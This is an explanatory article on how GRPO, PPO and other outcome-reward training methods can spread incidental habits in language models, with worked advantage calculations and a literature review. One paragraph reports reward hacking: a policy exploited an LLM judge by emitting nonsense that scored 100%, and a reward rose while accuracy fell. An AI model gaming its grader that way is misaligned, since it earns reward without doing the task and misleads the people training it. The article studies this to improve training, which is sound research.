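# How Reinforcement Learning Strengthens Incidental Habits Alongside Success

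## What it means for a habit to be reinforced alongside success

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program attempts a task and receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Since late 2024, developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have relied on it heavily for mathematics, programming and other work that a machine can check. The score usually arrives once, at the end of an attempt, and does not show which parts of the attempt helped to earn it. Training can therefore strengthen incidental behaviour, such as a repeated phrase or a detour. A hitchhiking behaviour is one that training makes more frequent although it did not help to earn the score.

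### One attempt at a small puzzle

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) print a transcript that has most of the elements needed for a habit to be reinforced alongside success. They asked a mid-sized model, DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, how many binary digits (bits) the base-16 number 66666 has. The model opens with "Hmm, let's see", recalls that each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits, and multiplies five digits by four to get 20, which is wrong. It then writes "Wait, is that always the case?" and concludes that it is. After a second "wait", it tries a different method and converts the number to decimal. The result, 419,430, lies between 2 to the 18th power and 2 to the 19th, so it takes 19 bits. The model notes that 19 and 20 disagree, redoes the whole conversion, and gets the same figures. It eventually finds that the first digit, 6, is 110 in binary, and that the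 zero needed to pad it to four places does not count. Its final answer, 19, is right.

The transcript comes from a finished model, but suppose it had been a training attempt. A checking program would have compared 19 with the answer key and returned a reward of 1. That reward would have applied to the "Hmm", the incorrect 20, the "Wait" that led nowhere, the proposal that led to the right answer, and the rechecking of arithmetic that was already correct.

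### The vocabulary of training

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. The text it writes before its answer is its reasoning text, or chain of thought. A rollout is the complete attempt, from the prompt to the final answer. Rollouts can be long. The 20 that Bogdan and colleagues collected on hard mathematics problems averaged 4,208 tokens and about 144 sentences.

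The outcome reward is a single score given at the end, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. When a program does the checking, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert gives the example of a model that has to add up the primes below 20. A simple text-matching rule extracts the final number, and if it is 77 the reward is 1, "regardless of how the model arrived at it". For code, the program runs a set of tests. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses a second model, trained on human preferences, as the grader. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, describes preference training as teaching taste and RLVR as teaching judgment.

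Training first subtracts a baseline, the reward expected before the attempt, from the actual reward. The difference is called the advantage. If the model solves the bits puzzle half the time, the baseline is 0.5, so a success has an advantage of +0.5 and a failure −0.5. If it solves the puzzle nine times in ten, a success has an advantage of only +0.1 and a failure −0.9. The advantage scales the update to each token's probability. A positive advantage makes the tokens in the rollout more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely.

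Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much each step of a rollout contributed to its reward. It matters because, according to the lay summary of the *VinePPO* paper, only a few of the many reasoning steps a model writes may make a difference. Many common training methods do not distinguish between the steps. Lambert explains that algorithms without a critic, a second network that predicts the reward at each token, give every token in the rollout the same advantage. According to Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, laboratories score whole answers because nobody has a good way to score individual tokens, and because a property such as passing the tests exists only once the answer is complete.

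### Karpathy's complaint

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and early member of OpenAI, objected to this arrangement in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview released on 17 October 2025. He described a model that makes a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem and gets three right. Training then raises the probability of every token in those three attempts, including the wrong turns the model took before it found the solution. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw" because a minute of work yields a single number, which training applies to the whole attempt. A person who had solved the problem would look back and sort the good moves from the bad. Karpathy called reinforcement learning terrible, but said everything before it was much worse because earlier models could only imitate people.

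This accurately describes one successful rollout but leaves open what happens over a whole training run. The false "20 bits" becomes more likely after the rollout that recovered from it, but less likely after rollouts that make the same mistake and never recover. *Reinforcement Learning for Grade-Schoolers* (Gwern, 2026) sketches the standard reply for children. A brain plays many games, and all the neurons that fired grow stronger after a win, even those that did nothing or did something bad, and weaker after a loss. Gwern concedes that this "may sound bad, but on average it works."

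Karpathy and Gwern can both be right, because Karpathy describes a single update and Gwern a long series of them. The open question is whether the undeserved reinforcement of a useless step persists over millions of attempts or cancels out, and whether the answer is the same for a mistake, a turn of phrase and a general writing style.

### A causal test

The natural test of whether a behaviour in a rollout helped is whether the reward would have been less likely without it. Given the text up to the point where the behaviour begins, the test compares the model's chance of success if it continues with the behaviour to its chance if it continues in some other way. If the two chances are equal, the behaviour did not help. If success is more likely without it, as with the detour to 20 bits, the behaviour did harm, but a rollout that happens to succeed still strengthens it.

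Bogdan and colleagues tested this experimentally. For each sentence of a rollout, they had the model finish the attempt 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from the point just before it, so that the model wrote something else there. They discarded replacements too close in meaning to the original and measured how far the two sets of final answers differed. In the bits puzzle, the chance of a right answer fell steadily over the stretch containing the false 20 and both early "waits", and jumped when the model proposed going through decimal. The paper lists five sentences that the model wrote in that spot on other tries, and only two of them led to the right answer. In one of the other three, the model set out to write the first digit in binary as 0110, which showed the troublesome zero, but it still got the wrong answer.

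Some earlier studies used a less compute-intensive test that interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. That test misses the decisive sentence, because the proposal in it helps the model answer only after the arithmetic that follows.

The resampling test is harder to apply to a habit than to a sentence, mainly because a reasoning model often regenerates an idea after someone has removed it. If someone cuts "Wait, let me check", the next sentence may well be "Actually, I should verify this". The final answer then stays the same, and the cut sentence looks useless even though the checking was essential. *Thought Branches* (2025), a follow-up on the same approach, therefore counts how many interventions it takes to keep an idea from coming back, and measures the idea's importance when it is absent from the whole reasoning text. Anything a model does dozens of times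 per rollout needs this stricter test.

### Four cases that look alike

The test is about reward, which can differ from the quality of the work. It also doesn't depend on where a habit came from. Taking both points into account gives four cases.

| Case | Reward without the habit | Quality of the work without it | Frequency during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful habit | Less likely | Worse | Rises |
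| Scorer preference | Less likely | As good or better | Rises |
| Habit already common beforehand | Not decisive | Not decisive | Roughly level |
| Hitchhiking behaviour | As likely, or more likely | As good or better | Rises |

**Helpful habits** can look like tics. Readers may soon tire of a model's repeated "Wait", but Bogdan and colleagues found that sentences that express doubt, backtrack or lay out a plan affected the final answer more than sentences that recall facts or do calculations. The evidence is modest because it comes from one main model and ten problems, chosen because the model solved them between a quarter and three quarters of the time. Their measure also counts any change in the answer, so a sentence can score as "important" by leading the model to a wrong answer. However, they cite earlier work in which backtracking raised accuracy. A habit can also help on average even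 if many instances of it do nothing, like the first "Wait" in the puzzle.

**Scorer preference** means that the grader itself gives higher scores to the habit. Karpathy told Patel about a run in which a language model judged mathematics solutions and the reward suddenly jumped to a perfect score. The solutions began sensibly and then dissolved into "dhdhdhdh", a string that was absent from the judge's training and that it happened to rate at 100%. The reward would have been lower without the nonsense, so the nonsense did earn it. This is reward hacking, or earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. Milder forms are easier to overlook. Lambert notes that early RLHF made the average response longer for marginal gains in preference rankings. Checking answers by program reduces the opportunities for reward hacking but does not eliminate them. Verma, whose book deals only with program-checked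 rewards, mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Fixing a scorer preference requires a better grader. Perfect credit assignment would make the problem worse because training would find the rewarded quirk faster.

**Habits already common beforehand** owe their frequency to earlier stages of training, in which models learn by imitating text. Karpathy recalled his surprise at how quickly a model picks up a conversational style from a little of this imitation. The model in the bits puzzle, for example, is "distilled", meaning that it learned to reason by imitating the outputs of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Its "Hmm, let's see" copies R1's manner, and no reward ever acted on the phrase in this model. The transcript doesn't show whether reward had acted on it in R1. This case covers habits whose frequency reinforcement learning left roughly unchanged. The boundary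 is one of degree, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already writes at least occasionally. Lambert describes RLVR as taking behaviours that worked sparingly in the base model and making them robust.

In the strict sense, **hitchhiking behaviour** is a habit that spreads during training alongside success without contributing to it. The term comes from genetics, where a useless gene variant can spread because it sits close to a useful one. Suppose a model opened 10% of its rollouts with "Hmm, let's see" before reinforcement learning and 60% afterwards, and the grader checks only the final number. Researchers then block the phrase and anything equivalent to it, and the model solves exactly as many problems as before, so the phrase had no part in its success. All of these facts are needed to show that a behaviour is hitchhiking, and published accounts of odd model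 behaviour rarely include them all.

### Why a rising frequency does not settle the matter

The most commonly reported fact about a habit is that it became more frequent during training. This is also the easiest fact to collect. The increase could occur because the habit helps the model succeed, because the scorer favours it, or because it happens to accompany success. Lambert writes that the algorithm makes behaviours "that are correlated with correct answers" more likely. "Correlated" is accurate because the update does not distinguish behaviours that cause success from those that merely accompany it.

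A habit can seem to spread even when its rate has not changed, because reinforcement learning often makes responses longer. If a model writes "wait" once every 500 tokens and its typical response grows from 1,000 tokens to 4,000, the word will appear eight times per response instead of two. The comparison also has to isolate the right stage of training. Reasoning models still go through a good deal of RLHF besides RLVR, so a mannerism in a released model may come from a learned reward model used at another stage, even if its mathematics training relied only on an answer key.

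If researchers remove a habit from a finished model and it still solves just as many problems, the habit may nonetheless have helped when the model was weaker. A learner may likewise keep counting on her fingers after she no longer needs to. To tell whether the habit was incidental, researchers would want to remove it from copies of the model saved while the habit was spreading, and score those copies with the grader used at the time.

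## How GRPO and PPO spread one reward over every token

Whether a useless habit can spread depends first on the number that multiplies the training update for each of its tokens. In most published work on reasoning models, that number comes from either proximal policy optimization (PPO) or group relative policy optimization (GRPO). PPO dominated early RLHF, but most open-source developers dropped its critic after the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its R1 model with GRPO, as Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) recount in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*. Both algorithms refine the same basic formula.

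### From expected reward to a push on each token

Training is meant to raise the expected reward, which is the average reward over every rollout the model might write, weighted by each rollout's probability. In *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) derive PPO, GRPO and their descendants from this one quantity.

The training procedure needs the gradient of the expected reward, meaning the direction in which to change the model's weights so that the expected reward rises fastest. Nobody can compute it directly, because that would mean summing over every possible text. But the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and this identity turns the sum into an average over rollouts that the model actually writes:

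> gradient of expected reward = average of [ reward × gradient of log P(rollout) ]

The probability of a rollout is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

> gradient of expected reward = average of [ reward × sum over tokens of the gradient of log P(token, given the text so far) ]

REINFORCE, published by Ronald Williams in 1992, computes the gradient of each token's log-probability. This gradient is the change in weights that would make the token more likely at that point. REINFORCE multiplies each gradient by the reward and adds up the results.

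A token cannot affect a reward that came before it, so a more careful version weights each token only by the rewards that come after it. If rewards arrive during the rollout, early and late tokens get different weights. With a single reward at the end and no discounting, every token gets the same weight. Jang shows that the update is therefore identical whether one treats the rollout as a single action or as thousands.

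Subtracting a baseline from the reward can make the estimate less noisy without changing its average. Suppose the model writes "Wait" at some point with probability 0.2. Language models turn a raw score for each token into a probability, and the push on the raw score of "Wait" is proportional to +0.8 when the model writes the word and to −0.2 when it writes something else. These pushes average to 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0. Multiplying both by the same baseline still gives an average of 0, and this is true of any baseline that does not depend on which token the model chooses at that point.

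### One advantage per rollout in GRPO

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) to avoid the cost of PPO's critic, which is usually about as large as the model itself. GRPO samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt, 64 in that paper, and uses their mean reward as the baseline. It then divides by the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards in the group vary:

> advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

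The formula has no term for a token's position in the text. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) proves that with one final reward and no discounting, every token in a rollout has the same advantage, including "irrelevant preamble and filler".

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets three right. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375. For rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is the square root of 0.375 × 0.625, or 0.484. Each token of a correct rollout therefore has an advantage of 0.625/0.484 = +1.29, and each token of a wrong one has −0.375/0.484 = −0.77. The three positive advantages and the five negative ones add up to zero. The same calculation for other groups of eight gives:

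| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Each token of a correct rollout | Each token of a wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.484 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

In Karpathy's example of three successes in a hundred attempts, each token of a successful rollout would have an advantage of about +5.7, and each token of a failed one about −0.18. He was right that the wrong turns in a rare success are strongly reinforced, but his account leaves out the 97 failed rollouts, each of which weakly discourages the tokens it contains.

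Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that the update for a whole group is the average log-probability gradient of the correct rollouts minus the average for the wrong ones, with the difference multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO thus strengthens whatever distinguishes the correct rollouts from the wrong ones in that particular group. If all eight rollouts begin with "Hmm", the gradients for that first token cancel exactly. Once the rollouts diverge, their tokens follow different texts, so the gradients no longer cancel exactly.

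If all eight attempts in a group succeed or all eight fail, their rewards are identical and the group produces no update. Bay and Yearick applied their formula to recorded success rates for 215,608 mathematics problems and estimated that 44% of groups of eight would produce no update. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, discards such groups and samples others.

### Standard deviation, length and clipping

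The advantage is only part of a token's final weight. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that two divisions in the original GRPO distort training.

**Division by the standard deviation** inflates the advantages in lopsided groups, which come from very easy or very hard problems. Liu and colleagues' alternative, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), only subtracts the mean from the reward. With three of eight correct, this gives advantages of +0.625 for correct answers and −0.375 for incorrect ones. The division narrows the gap between lopsided and evenly split groups, but the even ones still count for more. By Bay and Yearick's formula, the multiplier on the whole group's update is 0.33 with one success in eight and 0.5 with four. Without the division, the multipliers would be 0.11 and 0.25. *What Broke & Why* therefore overstates the effect when it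 says the original formula "nearly whispers" about evenly split prompts.

An individual successful rollout gets a stronger push when successes are rarer. Under GRPO, a lone success on a hard problem gets +2.65 on every token, compared with +1 for a success in an evenly split group, so any habits in the lone success are reinforced unusually strongly. Dr. GRPO reduces this imbalance, giving +0.875 and +0.5 respectively.

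Discarding unanimous groups introduces another error. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, only about a third of its groups of eight contain a success, and the mean reward in those groups is about 15%, so the baseline is too high. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this kind of error but doesn't remove it.

**Length normalization** divides a rollout's summed token updates by its number of tokens, so that long and short rollouts count equally. In the group with three successes, each token of a 500-token wrong answer gets −0.77/500, or about −0.0015, while each token of a 4,000-token wrong answer gets only about −0.0002. Longer wrong answers therefore get a smaller penalty on every token, including those responsible for the mistake. Among correct answers, tokens in shorter ones get a larger push upwards. The division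 also means that updates to a shared opening no longer cancel exactly. If the three correct rollouts are shorter than the five wrong ones, the "Hmm" that begins all eight gets a net push upwards from that group.

To test the effect, Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Responses grew longer under both as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward gains had slowed, while Dr. GRPO kept wrong answers substantially shorter. Many researchers had taken the growing responses of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early version of R1, as a sign that the model was learning to reflect. Liu and colleagues argue that the averaging rule may account for part of that growth. How much is unclear, since the training objective given in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) does not divide by length. All five open-source PPO programs that Liu and colleagues checked also divided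 by response length, although the PPO formula does not.

**Clipping** limits how far a token's probability can move from one batch of rollouts. Training often makes several updates from the same batch, and each update computes the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote it. If the limits are 0.8 and 1.2, for example, a token with a positive advantage gets no further push once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage gets none once its ratio drops below 0.8.

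Tokens in the same rollout can then have different weights, but the weights depend on how far each token's probability has moved, not on whether the token helped. Clipping also restricts rare tokens more than common ones. A token with a probability of 0.01 stops at 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. DAPO raises the upper limit to give rare tokens more room. Another variant, GSPO, computes a single ratio for the whole rollout, so its tokens reach the limit together. Clipping has no effect on the first update from each batch, when every ratio is 1, and *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch.

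Many versions of both algorithms also penalize the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. This penalty acts on each token whether or not the rollout succeeded, so it can limit the spread of an incidental habit. DAPO and Dr. GRPO leave it out.

### PPO and the value of a prefix

PPO replaces GRPO's single baseline with a critic's prediction at every token. The critic estimates the value of the text so far, which is the chance that the model will succeed if it continues from there. A setting called lambda, between 0 and 1, determines how heavily the advantage relies on these predictions.

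At lambda = 0, a token's advantage is the change in the critic's prediction from just before the token to just after it. For the last token, the actual reward replaces the later prediction. At higher settings, the advantage also includes the changes at later tokens, each multiplied by lambda once for every token of distance. At lambda = 1, the later changes count in full and the predictions in between cancel, which leaves the reward minus the prediction just before the token. For example, if the critic predicts V1, V2 and V3 before the three tokens of a rollout, the first token's advantage is (V2 − V1) + (V3 − V2) + (reward − V3) = reward − V1.

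The bits puzzle shows the difference. The table treats each step as a single token and uses made-up values to represent a perfect critic's estimates. The model solves the puzzle half the time, and it succeeds in this rollout.

| Step | Value before | Value after | Advantage, lambda = 0 | Lambda = 0.5 | Lambda = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hmm" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.06 | +0.5 |
| False "20 bits" | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 | +0.11 | +0.5 |
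| Switch to decimal | 0.3 | 0.9 | +0.6 | +0.63 | +0.7 |
| Needless recheck | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | +0.05 | +0.1 |
| Final answer | 0.9 | 1 (reward) | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

GRPO would give all five steps +1. PPO at lambda = 1 still reinforces the false step, because the rollout succeeded. The critic's estimates show up only in the differences between adjacent advantages. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that at lambda = 1 each difference is exactly the change in predicted value.

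An inert token is one whose choice does not change the chance of success, given the text before it. It leaves the value unchanged, so its advantage is exactly zero with a perfect critic and lambda = 0. With lambda = 0.95, a common default, it still gets credit for value changes that happen soon afterwards. It gets about half the credit for a change 13 tokens later, but less than 1% for one 100 tokens later. An inert token just before a decisive step therefore gets nearly as much credit as the step itself, while one far from any such step gets almost none.

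### How well critics work on long reasoning

Real critics are far from perfect, and they can make a model worse at long reasoning. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found that PPO with the usual settings made a model's responses shorter and its mathematics worse. As is common, they had started the critic from a reward model. Reward models learn to score finished answers and tend to give unfinished text low scores, so the critic's predictions rose as a response went on. This inflated the advantages of early tokens because of their position, which taught the model to stop sooner.

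The default lambda of 0.95 caused a second problem. The critic's training targets depended on it, so the final reward shrank to almost nothing before it reached the early tokens. Yuan and colleagues trained the critic in advance on a fixed model's rollouts and set lambda to 1 for the critic while keeping 0.95 for the model. The score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 5.6 to 49.0. *VAPO* (2025) adopted both changes.

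Even a critic that starts well may not learn to distinguish one token from another. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) estimated the true value at points within a response by having the model continue from each point many times. The true values often jumped, while the critic's predictions stayed nearly flat. During training, the critic got better at distinguishing good responses from bad ones but worse at tracking changes in value within a response.

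Li and colleagues trace this partly to the critic's targets. Every position in a response has the same target, the final reward, so the squared error penalizes any variation in the critic's predictions between positions. Neighbouring prefixes also differ by only one token and produce almost the same update. Training the critic on three widely spaced positions per response reduced its error within responses by 11 to 36%, depending on the position.

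Wang and colleagues also gave the critic an easier test, which was to predict whether the value rises or falls between two points. In one response, the model went from the correct sin²x = 0 to the false claim that x = 0 is the only solution. The chance of success fell by 0.99, but the critic predicted a slight rise. Overall, the critic got the direction right 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end, no better than chance. Noise in the estimates of the true value could explain some of the misses. But in a separate test with a fixed model, standard critics reached only about 51% even when the noisiest cases were left out. Wang and colleagues' redesigned critic reached 54% on the same cases. It also raised average mathematics scores by 7 to 8 points over ordinary PPO, so even a small gain in the critic's accuracy may help.

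A critic that predicts nearly the same value at every token removes much of the difference between PPO and GRPO. At lambda = 1, every token gets nearly the same advantage because nearly the same value is subtracted for each. At a small lambda, most of the value change appears at the end, where the actual reward replaces the prediction, so the last few tokens get the credit whether or not they contributed to the reward.

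Critics can still be useful. Across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, Wei and colleagues found that PPO generally did better when each update drew on few rollouts. On mathematics, the best PPO version led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with 4 or 16 rollouts per update, but GRPO matched or beat it at 1,024. On longer command-line tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at 128 and 512 rollouts, and the two tied at 2,048. The conditions favoured PPO, because the critics were also given reference answers or grading tests.

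In simple control tasks, such as balancing a pendulum, PPO scored almost the same at lambda = 1 as it did with a slightly lower lambda. The critic seems to have helped in these tasks mainly as a better baseline, and less by identifying useful actions. Relying on it heavily biased the average update away from the true gradient, which larger batches cannot correct.

Researchers disagree about the best lambda for the model's own updates. *Reinforced MLLM* (2025), a survey, cites Open-Reasoner-Zero's success with plain PPO at lambda = 1. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that training was unstable at lambda = 1 and stable below it, but the runs used only four and eight problems. *EVPO* (2026) suggests first checking whether the critic is helping or hurting. It finds that the sign of the critic's explained variance, a measure of how well its predictions track the actual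 rewards, is a reliable indicator. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) instead has the critic write out its reasoning before it gives a number, which makes its ranking of possible next steps more reliable.

### Training on successes only

Some methods train only on correct rollouts. In rejection sampling fine-tuning, one of the methods that *DeepSeekMath* compares, developers discard the wrong rollouts and train the model to imitate the rest. In the group of eight, each token in the three correct rollouts has a weight of 1, and each token in the five wrong ones has 0.

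If the same false step appears in one correct rollout and four wrong ones, GRPO gives it a total of 1.29 − 4 × 0.77, or about −1.8, ignoring length. Imitating successes gives it +1. The step can then become less likely only indirectly, when the other two correct rollouts strengthen its alternatives, since the probabilities at each point must add up to one. Karpathy's description fits imitation better than GRPO.

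If the rollouts come fresh from the current model each time, imitating successes amounts to REINFORCE with a baseline of zero. On average, it pushes in the same direction as REINFORCE with a better baseline, but with more noise. Whether useless tokens gain on average therefore doesn't depend on whether failures push them down. If the rollouts are instead a fixed collection from the starting model, a habit that happens to be overrepresented among the successes stays overrepresented, and every pass through the data reinforces it again. *DeepSeekMath* found that fresh sampling was about as good as a fixed collection early in training and clearly better later, though it compared only accuracy on two benchmarks and did not track habits.

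## When a useless token is strengthened and when it is not

Under GRPO, a useless "Hmm" in a correct rollout gets the same advantage as the step that solved the problem. This undeserved credit averages to exactly zero over everything the model might have written. The proof is short, and real training can depart from this result where the proof's assumptions fail.

### Why the average push is zero

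Take a point in a rollout where the next token is inert, so the chance of success is the same number, V, whichever token the model writes. With a baseline b, the average advantage is V − b for every possible token. Weighting each token's push by its probability gives the average push on the model's weights:

> average push = sum over tokens of [ P(token) × (V − b) × gradient of log P(token) ]
>
> = (V − b) × sum over tokens of the gradient of P(token)
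>
> = (V − b) × gradient of 1 = 0

The second line uses the identity behind REINFORCE. The last line follows because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are.

The same proof applies to any token if the reward came before it. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, an appendix to its introductory course Spinning Up, explains why the proof normally fails for later rewards. Suppose someone chooses each morning, with even odds, between jogging and going to work early. If you learn that she went to work early, you know she skipped the jog, but learning what happened the day before leaves the odds at 50-50. A later reward usually carries information about which token was chosen, because success is more common after a helpful token. But if "Hmm" is inert, learning that the rollout succeeded doesn't change the odds that it contained "Hmm", so the proof still applies.

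### Sampling as a randomized trial

For a token that does matter, the same reasoning gives the size of the push. Suppose the model writes "Wait" with probability p. As *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) derives, the push on the raw score of "Wait" is the advantage times (1 − p) when the model writes the word, and the advantage times −p when it writes something else. The average is

> p × (1 − p) × (success rate with "Wait" − success rate without it)

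The difference in brackets is what a randomized trial estimates, because a random draw decides which rollouts get the "Wait". The text before that point is the same with or without it, so nothing earlier can distort the comparison. The factor p × (1 − p) is at most 0.25 and is close to zero for words the model almost always or almost never writes.

In the bits puzzle, the made-up chance of success was 0.5 before the false "20 bits" and 0.3 after it. If the model makes this mistake half the time, its chance of success without the mistake must be 0.7, and the average push is 0.25 × (0.3 − 0.7) = −0.1. Three in ten rollouts with the mistake succeed and strengthen it, as Karpathy complained, but the average push weakens it.

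A token can correlate with success without being strengthened. Suppose half of all rollouts are on track and succeed 90% of the time, while the rest succeed 10% of the time. The model writes "Easy" in 60% of the rollouts that are on track and in 10% of the others. Rollouts with "Easy" then succeed 79% of the time and rollouts without it 35%. But the model writes the word when the rollout is already on track or not, and the word doesn't affect the outcome, so the average push on it is zero in both situations. Lambert's remark that training strengthens whatever correlates with correct answers needs this qualification.

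The proof assumes that the model draws its tokens from the same distribution that training adjusts, and that the weight on a token depends on the choice of token only through the reward. Some of GRPO's known distortions meet the second condition. The scaling from dividing by the standard deviation depends only on the group's rewards, and so does the baseline error that *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* describes. These distortions overstate or understate advantages on hard and easy prompts, but they do so equally for every inert alternative, so the average push stays at zero.

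A useless habit can still grow through chance, weights it shares with useful behaviour, an early choice that leads to it, or a biased training rule.

### Chance in finite batches

Training estimates the average push from a limited number of rollouts. Consider again a group of eight rollouts with three correct, and suppose that "Hmm" opens three of the eight and is unrelated to which ones succeed. There are 56 equally likely ways to place the three "Hmm"s. The table uses Dr. GRPO's advantages, +0.625 for a correct rollout and −0.375 for a wrong one, to keep the numbers exact. GRPO would divide every push by 0.484.

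| Correct rollouts among the three with "Hmm" | Placements | Net push on "Hmm" | Placements × push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −1.125 | −11.25 |
| 1 | 30 | −0.125 | −3.75 |
| 2 | 15 | +0.875 | +13.125 |
| 3 | 1 | +1.875 | +1.875 |
| All | 56 | | 0 |

"Hmm" gains in 16 placements and loses in 40, but the gains are larger on average than the losses, so the average change over all 56 is zero. With five correct rollouts instead of three, it would gain in 40 placements and lose in 16, and the average would still be zero. The share of groups in which a habit gains therefore doesn't predict whether it will spread.

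*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) splits a token's update into the part due to its own contribution and the part due to all the other tokens in the rollout. An inert token's update consists only of the second part, which is pure noise and can be large in a long rollout.

Random pushes in successive updates may not cancel out, so the habit can drift up or down over a training run. They also tend to make rare habits slightly more likely and very common ones slightly less likely. Suppose "Hmm" has a probability of 0.10, and chance moves its raw score up or down by 1 with equal odds. Its probability becomes 0.23 or 0.04, which averages 0.14. In a simulation consistent with this, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) trained a two-option model with unclipped GRPO on spurious rewards, and the model's choices became more varied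 only when one option had started out heavily favoured.

Larger batches prevent this kind of strengthening. They reduce the noise, and the lopsided effect shrinks even faster because it depends on the square of the step size.

### Shared weights

The proof concerns the push that an inert token generates itself. Other tokens can still move its probability because the whole model uses the same weights. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, write the effect of one small update on a token j as a sum over all N tokens in the batch:

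> change in log P(token j) ≈ (learning rate / N) × sum over tokens k of [ advantage of k × overlap between the gradients of j and k ]

The overlap is the dot product of the two gradients. It is positive if the change in weights that makes k more likely also makes j more likely. One term of the sum is token j's overlap with itself, multiplied by j's advantage. The other terms come from the other tokens in the batch.

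To see which overlaps matter, Cheng and colleagues approximated the gradients using only the model's last layer. The overlap between two occurrences of the same word is then the similarity of the model's internal states at those two points, multiplied by (1 − p) for each occurrence, where p is the probability the model gave the word there. For two occurrences of "Wait", these factors multiply to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if each had a probability of 0.2, but to only 0.0025 if each had a probability of 0.95. Different words usually overlap little, so strong overlap occurs mostly between repetitions of a word that the model was unsure about writing.

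Suppose "Wait" leads to a useful check in hard algebra but does nothing in simple addition. If the two uses overlap half as much as the algebra use overlaps with itself, "Wait" gains about half as much in addition as in algebra. Because it has no effect in addition, rewards on those problems don't push it up or down on average, so they don't offset the gain. The counterpart in genetics is pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits.

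Cheng and colleagues checked the formula by leaving selected tokens out of an update and measuring how another token's probability changed. That probability fell about half the time when they left out random tokens, and about 75% of the time when they left out occurrences of the same word that the model had also been unsure about. They also found that the probabilities of nearly half of all tokens moved in the opposite direction to their own rollout's advantage. Wrong rollouts can offset correct ones on the words they share, so this overlap can remove habits as well as spread them.

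Even a mildly harmful behaviour can spread this way. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) analyses a simplified model that chooses among whole answers, each described by a list of features. An answer's raw score changes with its own probability times its advantage, plus the same product for every other answer, each multiplied by the overlap between the two answers' features. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.1 and an advantage of −0.2, so its own term is −0.02. A better answer with a probability of 0.3, an advantage of +0.4 and an overlap of 0.5 adds 0.06. If the remaining answers share no features with the worse answer, its raw score rises by 0.04.

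This analysis uses exact gradients, which is equivalent to having unlimited data, so the effect isn't sampling noise. More data of the same kind only strengthens the token more consistently. Data that separates the two uses would help, such as tasks on which a needless "Wait" lowers the reward.

### Bundled choices

When a model begins a response in a certain tone, language or format, that choice often determines much of what follows. Comparing sampled responses then tests all these features together rather than separately.

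Suppose a model starts 30% of its rollouts in a brisk style and the rest in a plain one. The brisk style leads it to check its work more often and raises its success rate from 50% to 60%. Exclamation marks appear in 80% of brisk rollouts and 10% of plain ones, and never affect the answer. Training favours the brisk style, whose share grows to 90%. The proportion of rollouts with exclamation marks therefore rises from 31% to 73%, even though training has no average direct effect on their probability and their frequency within each style stays the same.

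Unlike the word "Easy" in the earlier example, the choice of style comes before the success and helps cause it. More data would establish the brisk style's advantage more firmly and spread the exclamation marks faster. Brisk rollouts without exclamation marks succeed just as often as those with them, so training doesn't make the marks less likely again.

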